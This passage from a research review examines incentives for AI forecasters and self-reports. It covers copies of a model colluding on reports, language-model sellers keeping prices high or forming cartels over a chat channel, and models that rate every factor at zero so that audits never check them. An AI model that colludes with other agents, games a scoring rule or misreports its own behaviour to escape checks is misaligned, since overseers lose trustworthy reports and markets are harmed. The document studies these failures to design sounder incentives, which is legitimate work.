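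For near-identical models, the ordinary Brier reward is safer than the schemes meant to prevent arbitrage, as long as outcomes are available. Arbitrage under the Brier reward comes entirely from disagreement, so copies with the same belief maximize their total reward by reporting it. Under difference scores, their total is zero whatever they report, so even a tiny outside goal could determine their reports. Neyman and Roughgarden's contract rewards them for misreporting together.

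### How often different models make the same mistakes

Models can also agree on a wrong answer because they all believe it. Their reports are honest, so this isn't collusion, and better incentives won't fix it. Changing the rewards could help distinguish the two cases, since it would give colluders a reason to change their reports but not honest forecasters who share a misconception.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different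 companies. Some of this agreement probably arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would affect people too.

Newer work shows the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

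A high correlation between two models' forecast errors is weak evidence that they make the same mistakes, because both errors, y − x, contain the same outcome x, which alone produces a high correlation. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, which Spiro compares with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But if two forecasters picked independent random numbers between 0 and 1, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75 on questions that resolve Yes half the time. All three models also overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. These models are now old, and they answered without searching for evidence.

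Agreement among forecasters is less informative when they share errors. If three forecasters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority answer is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, it is right only 80% of the time.

Shared errors also raise the rewards in peer prediction. In the earlier example of Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, honest forecasters with independent errors had an expected reward of 0.18. Two honest forecasters that always make the same mistakes would have an expected reward of 0.50, although they are no more accurate. A developer who selected models by this reward would favor those that resemble each other. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when one model graded others against its own answers. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company.

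### Language models that keep prices high without an agreement

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models collude on forecasts. The closest evidence comes from simulated markets, where each seller can gain customers by undercutting its rivals but all earn more if prices stay high. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without communicating.

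In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told language models to maximize profit. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid price wars. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording greatly affected how high prices went. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that sold several products divided the market between them.

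Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested which differences between sellers prevent this. They used models based on DeepSeek-R1 and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level:

| Sellers | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Two similar models told to value long-run profit | 22% |
| One values long-run profit, the other short-run profit | 10% |
| One sees more market data than the other | 7% |
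| One model has 32 billion weights, the other 14 billion | 21% |
| Three similar models | 36% |
| Five similar models | 3% |

Differences in goals or information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning kept to a minimum, in markets of four sellers. On Lee's scale, 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. In markets where all the sellers used the same company's model, profits averaged 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and −15% for GPT. GPT's profits were low because it set prices above even the monopoly level.

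Mixing models did not reliably help. Mixed markets averaged 31% and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 92%, more than markets using either model alone. Markets with one model from each company averaged 2%, but this drop was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of mixtures tested (p = 0.117). Lee's results also show that having four sellers does not guarantee competition.

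The information models receive may matter as much as the choice of model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that models could sustain high prices when they set a price every period and saw the full history of their rivals' prices. Models that updated less often, using summaries of their own profits, moved toward competitive prices. The setups differed in several ways, so the price history alone may not explain the result.

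These sellers could respond to each other's past choices, whereas a forecaster that answers once without seeing other reports cannot reward or punish a rival. The experiments are therefore most relevant to forecasters that interact repeatedly and see each other's past reports. If they can also talk, they can collude openly. In the simulated auctions described in *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels without being told to.

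### Which remedies have been tested

Researchers have tested whether using diverse models reduces high prices, with mixed results, but apparently have not tested whether it reduces collusion on forecasts. Diversity would make peer prediction safer if the models' errors were independent, but the work on shared errors suggests that choosing models from different companies is not enough to ensure this. Models with different information or search tools seem more promising. Under ordinary proper scores, however, models that disagree more can also gain more from arbitrage. If one forecaster believes the probability is 0.2 and another believes it is 0.8, they can gain nine times as much as a pair who believe 0.4 and 0.6.

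Telling models not to collude may not work, though it is the easiest remedy. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that outside enforcement reduced collusion in simulated markets, while a prohibition in the prompt did not. Forecasting tournaments can enforce some rules, such as Metaculus's limit of one prize-eligible bot per user, but that limit doesn't stop different users from building bots on the same model.

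Hidden pairings don't prevent arbitrage, as the example with four forecasters shows, but they could make it harder for a model to recognize a copy of itself and adjust its answer. Hiding past reports would remove the information that Bichler and colleagues' high-price models had. Neither measure appears to have been tested on forecasters.

Occasional checks against real outcomes have the clearest theoretical case. In the earlier example of Miller and colleagues' peer-prediction scheme, two forecasters who are each right 80% of the time earn 0.898 each by always saying "high" and 0.782 each by being honest. Suppose that 5% of the questions will resolve, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. On those questions, the designer replaces the peer score with a bonus for a right answer. If the bonus is above about 7.3, the pair earns more by being honest. If it is above 11.4, a forecaster whose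 research points to "low" earns more by saying so, even if the other always says "high".

No one seems to have tried this with language models. The checks would also allow arbitrage if they scored probabilities with a proper scoring rule, because forecasters who disagreed could still gain by reporting the same probability. They would be more useful against shared error, since a designer could use the resolved questions to measure how often each pair of models is wrong together, then discount that pair's agreement on other questions. Kim and colleagues recommend a similar correction when one model grades another, adjusted separately for each pair.

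## Whether people and language models respond to truthful incentives

The theorems about honest reporting assume that a forecaster finds the strategy with the highest expected reward. Experimenters can test this by telling participants the probability p, so that any report y other than p is plainly false. In the best-known test, people reported falsely more often when they knew exactly how a truthful rule would determine their pay.

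### Explaining the payment to people

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized scoring rule in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. Under this rule, the Brier reward is the participant's chance of winning a fixed $8 prize. A report of 0.8 gives a 96% chance of winning if the event happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't. Honest reporting gives the best overall chance of winning, regardless of the participant's attitude to risk, because the size of the prize never changes.

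Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance that a random draw would select the red one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. They then had to report that chance. The instructions told everyone that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. Groups of about 60 people differed in what else they learned:

| Further information about the payment | False reports | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
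|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A short description of the procedure, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same chances, plus a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Another group received no further information at the start, but after each round participants saw the chance of winning that their reports had earned. The group's rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

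False reports in the fully informed group were off by 17 percentage points on average, and when the true chance wasn't 50%, more than half of them fell between it and 50%. The payments make such reports tempting. A participant who knows the chance of red is 80% can report 70% instead, which lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. That looks like a good trade to someone who forgets that red is four times as likely. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%, because the penalty for misreporting grows slowly near the truth. One participant explained that a report of 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

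Danz and colleagues compared the groups to estimate why fully informed participants made false reports on uneven chances. They attribute roughly 38% of these reports to the task itself, for example through confusion about what it asked, 25% to difficulty in combining the two chances, and the remaining 37% to other features of the payment, such as the appeal of hedging. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. In a separate test, 162 people chose directly from a list of these pairs of chances, with no mention of beliefs, and most did not choose the best pair.

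Misreporting of this kind can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on competition and asked participants how likely they were to have come first in a group of four. When participants weren't given details of the payment, men put their chances 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. When they were given the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

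### Later tests of the same rule

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull toward 50%. This makes an error in the original analysis unlikely, but it doesn't show that the effect would appear with other participants or a different experiment screen.

Healy and Kagel question this. On easy questions, they found very little misreporting under the binarized rule, and hiding the incentives worked about as well as showing them. On hard questions, they attributed misreports to confusion and mistakes. When they repeated Danz and colleagues' experiment, the results depended on the interface. The original screen showed both chances of winning and updated them as the participant moved a slider, which may have made hedging unusually easy to notice.

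Other evidence favors simple questions. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, tested a different truthful method, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. The participant names a probability, and a randomly drawn number determines whether the prize depends on the event or on a lottery whose chance of winning equals that number. False reports again increased when Sun revealed the incentives, which Sun attributes to misunderstanding. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared both methods with plain, unpaid questions online and found that the theoretical advantages of the paid methods did not always produce better data. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, tried to repeat Danz and colleagues' experiment at a conference, but the results were inconclusive because only 8 people took part instead of the planned 140.

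A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage honest reports. That seems too strong as a general claim, given how much the interface mattered in Healy and Kagel's work. But a designer can't assume that a truthful rule works better as people learn more about it.

### Paid workers in a peer-prediction game

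Peer prediction gives participants another problem, because honesty is only one of several equilibria. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested which equilibrium people reach. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and told them a Halloween story in which a group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise give out gummy bears. Each player privately received a candy and then claimed to have one kind or the other.

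In the first version, three players met for 20 rounds and could see summaries of each other's past claims, but could not talk. Each player's payment depended on a randomly chosen partner's claim:

| Player's claim | Partner claims M&M's | Partner claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the others are honest, a player with M&M's expects about $0.92 for admitting it and $0.67 for lying, so honesty is an equilibrium. It pays each player $0.91 a round on average, but if everyone always claims M&M's, everyone gets $1.50. All three players did this in 8% of games at the start and about 46% by the end. About 5% of games ended with everyone honest.

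Gao and colleagues then changed the payments to make this harder. When both uniform answers paid $1.50, players couldn't tell from the payments which one to choose, yet players in 36% of games settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common candy. In two four-player versions, the researchers either removed the equilibria in which everyone gives the same answer or lowered their payment to $0.15, compared with $0.50 for honesty. Almost no groups settled on a uniform answer, but none settled on honesty either. Only 20% and 16% of players in these versions, respectively, were honest throughout.

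The researchers also paid some workers a flat $0.90 a round, whatever they claimed. Two thirds of those workers were honest in every round. They played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the payment rule was not the only difference between them and the other workers, but the gap in honesty is large.

These workers could answer honestly without effort, since they only had to name the candy on the screen. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where an honest answer takes much more effort than a strategic one. A flat payment gives a forecaster no reason to do research or to resist an outside goal. Peer prediction has done better elsewhere. Gao and colleagues cite a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the Bayesian truth serum determined their reward. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) found that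 peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets on a live polling platform. Perhaps strategic answers spread less easily where participants don't play the same small game 20 times with the same partners.

### When the report determines the chance of a check

Language models might follow a payment formula more faithfully than students do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, tested this with models' reports about their own behavior. A model answers a question, then rates from 0 to 1 how much each factor, such as a paragraph or a number in the question, influenced its answer. A factor's true influence is the probability that the answer changes when the researchers replace that factor. They estimate this probability from three replacements and penalize the model by the squared gap between its rating and the share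 of replacements that changed the answer.

This is a proper score if the researchers check every factor. They could save money by checking mainly the factors that the model rates as important, but the score would then no longer reward honesty.

Suppose two factors each have a true influence of 0.8 and researchers can check only one. An honest model's expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.053, because three replacements can't produce an estimate of exactly 0.8. Ordinarily this doesn't matter, since the noise adds the same amount to the expected penalty for every report. But if the chance of a check is proportional to the rating, a model that rates both factors 0 is never checked and receives no penalty.

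A bonus for each checked factor creates the opposite problem, because the model can then raise its score by claiming that irrelevant factors mattered. Adding a constant to a proper score is harmless only if the forecaster receives the constant whatever it reports.

Zhang and colleagues' repair is to spend a fixed part of the budget on checks that don't depend on the report. If that part is 10%, each factor in the example has at least a 5% chance of a check. Rating both factors 0 then has an expected penalty of

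2 × 0.05 × (0.8² + 0.053) ≈ 0.069

which is more than the 0.053 for honesty. The minimum has to be higher when influences are harder to measure. If both were 0.5, Zhang and colleagues' formula would require more than 25% of the budget.

Their theorem compares honesty only with rating everything 0, and a model can still gain by lying about a single factor after the repair. Suppose the two influences are 0.5 and 1, and 10% of the budget goes to fixed checks. An honest model expects a penalty of about 0.029, but it can cut this to about 0.017 by rating the first factor 0 and the second honestly. This moves most of the first factor's checks to the second, where an honest rating incurs no penalty because replacing that factor always changes the answer. Making every check independent of the report removes this incentive. Dividing each penalty by the chance of its check, as Chen and colleagues do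 for decisions, would also remove it, but the penalty for a factor with a 5% chance of being checked would then be 20 times as large.

Zhang and colleagues used 4,000 real examples to simulate an agent that always chose its best report. When checks were proportional to the ratings, the agent reported 63.1% of factors honestly and rated the rest at 0. It was always honest when checks didn't depend on the ratings, and honest about 98% of the time with the 10% minimum. The pattern was the same with the log and spherical scores.

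### What five commercial models did

The researchers then gave five models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families a menu of possible reports, including the truthful one, one that rated everything 0, and one that rated everything highly. When the menu showed the expected reward for each option, the models almost always chose to rate everything 0 if checks depended on the ratings, and chose the truthful report if they didn't. When the prompt only described how the checks worked, the models chose the truthful report much less often.

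The first result is weak evidence of strategic reasoning, because the prompt told the models to pick the option with the highest reward shown, which takes little more than finding the largest number in a list. It does show that any preference for honesty didn't stop them from choosing a false report.

The second result may have occurred because the models failed to work out the best strategy or because they could not identify the true report. In one case, a model attributed its answer to a single paragraph, although replacing any of the ten paragraphs changed the answer. A model that is wrong about itself could follow the incentive correctly and still choose a false report. Danz and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by telling people the probability. Nobody seems to have repeated their comparison with language models, though it would take few resources.

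In a third test, the models played repeated rounds and saw their total reward. They rated more of the influential factors at 0 when checks depended on the ratings, and the effect was clearer in the two strongest models over 20 rounds. So models can learn an incentive from feedback even when they don't infer it from a description.

### Betting with imaginary money

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether models forecast more accurately when they bet on their predictions. Three models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predicted whether each of six other models would correctly answer each of 100 math and logic questions. In one condition, they answered only yes or no. In the other, they also bet between 1 and 100,000 imaginary coins on each prediction at even odds. They started with a million coins and were told to finish with as many as possible.

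Accuracy was 79.1% without stakes and 81.5% with them. With nine runs per condition, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The models with stakes improved more over the four rounds, by 12.0 percentage points against 2.9 (p = 0.011). But they started lower, at 75.3% against 79.4%, which accounts for almost half of the difference in improvement. In the last round they led by 4.9 points.

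The size of the stakes was more informative:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The models evidently had some idea of which predictions were likely to be correct, which yes-or-no answers alone would not have shown. The experiment doesn't show that money was needed to reveal this, because no group simply stated a probability.

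The stakes are also a poor measure of p. At even odds, a forecaster maximizes its expected balance by betting as much as it can on its surest predictions. In the first round alone, this strategy would have put 100,000 coins on each of the ten surest predictions, for a total of 90 such bets across the nine runs. In the whole experiment, only 170 of 5,400 bets were above 40,000 coins, and in one run Qwen staked a single coin on each prediction in the first round. The models were either cautious about losing coins or not calculating the best strategy, and the stakes alone don't show which.

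### Whether there is a stable belief to report

A forecaster can report its belief only if it has one. Researchers use consistency tests to look for a stable belief, asking related questions and checking whether the answers obey the laws of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, and an event can't be less likely than the same event combined with a further condition. These tests don't require knowing the outcomes, so researchers can run them on questions about 2100.

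Inconsistent forecasts are a mistake under a proper score, whatever the forecaster believes. Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Its squared errors add up to 0.52 whether or not the event happens, but would have added up to 0.50 if it had said 50% both times. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set has a lower total squared error whatever happens. A model that gives inconsistent forecasts therefore can't be maximizing its expected score under any single set of beliefs.

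The failure may just be noise. If a model's answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum of two independent answers has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a sum of 1.15 is unremarkable. Averaging 25 answers to each question would cut that to about 0.03. Such noise is a real concern because a model's probability depends partly on the reasoning it happens to write first. A model's average belief can be fairly stable even if a single answer is a poor guide to it.

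Consistency tests can also detect some kinds of misreporting. The next table takes a forecaster that gives an event a 70% chance, and gives three candidates in an election chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. It shows the total of its reports under incentives from earlier sections:

| What the forecaster does | Event and its opposite | Three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adds 0.1 to every probability to get attention | 1.20 | 1.30 |
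| Moves away from 0.5 to beat a rival | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Answers as if one candidate had already won | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A test with only two outcomes misses the third forecaster, because its exaggerations cancel out. No test of this kind detects the last forecaster, whose answers are consistent with a belief it doesn't hold. Consistency is therefore necessary for a full set of honest reports but far from sufficient.

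The evidence on current models is mixed. Paleka and colleagues judged that 2025 models were not very consistent across related questions, while Smolin and Wilder found that a capable model's answers about a single case were largely consistent with one another. Consistency within a single case is easier to achieve, so a model could have it without being consistent across related questions.

### Reading an incentive and learning from one

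A model that is told how its forecasts will be scored responds to the incentive only if it understands the rule, works out the best report and is inclined to give it. Training on the score requires none of this, because it reinforces whichever reports score higher.

Testing a scheme with prompts therefore can't rule out loopholes that a model would learn to exploit in training. Zhang and colleagues' models often missed the best strategy when they had only a description of the checks, so a developer might conclude that checks aimed at high ratings are safe in practice. But a model trained on those rewards would sometimes rate everything 0 by chance, escape the penalty, and become more likely to do so again.

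Training can also make a good rule work when explaining it doesn't. In Damani and colleagues' main test, adding a Brier term to the training reward improved calibration far more than instructions did. Small departures from the truth barely change the expected penalty, which is an obstacle for both training and explanation. But over many repetitions, training can add up differences in reward that a reader would dismiss.

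People who learn from feedback don't always settle on the answer that training would favor. Repetition led many groups in Gao and colleagues' game to the answer that paid best, but it led people in Danz and colleagues' experiment away from the honest report, even though that report had the highest expected reward. A person can dislike a 36% chance of winning under one outcome enough to accept a lower overall chance. Training on average reward optimizes only the average, so with enough varied examples it should favor the honest report. A trained model may still hedge when a prompt describes payments, because it also learned from text by people who hedge.

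The experiments on people suggest that a developer who states the incentive in a prompt should say that honest reporting earns the most and leave out the formula. This works only if the statement is true and the model believes it. A capable model could test the statement against any description of the scheme it finds, and if the checks depend on what it reports, it would find that the statement is false.
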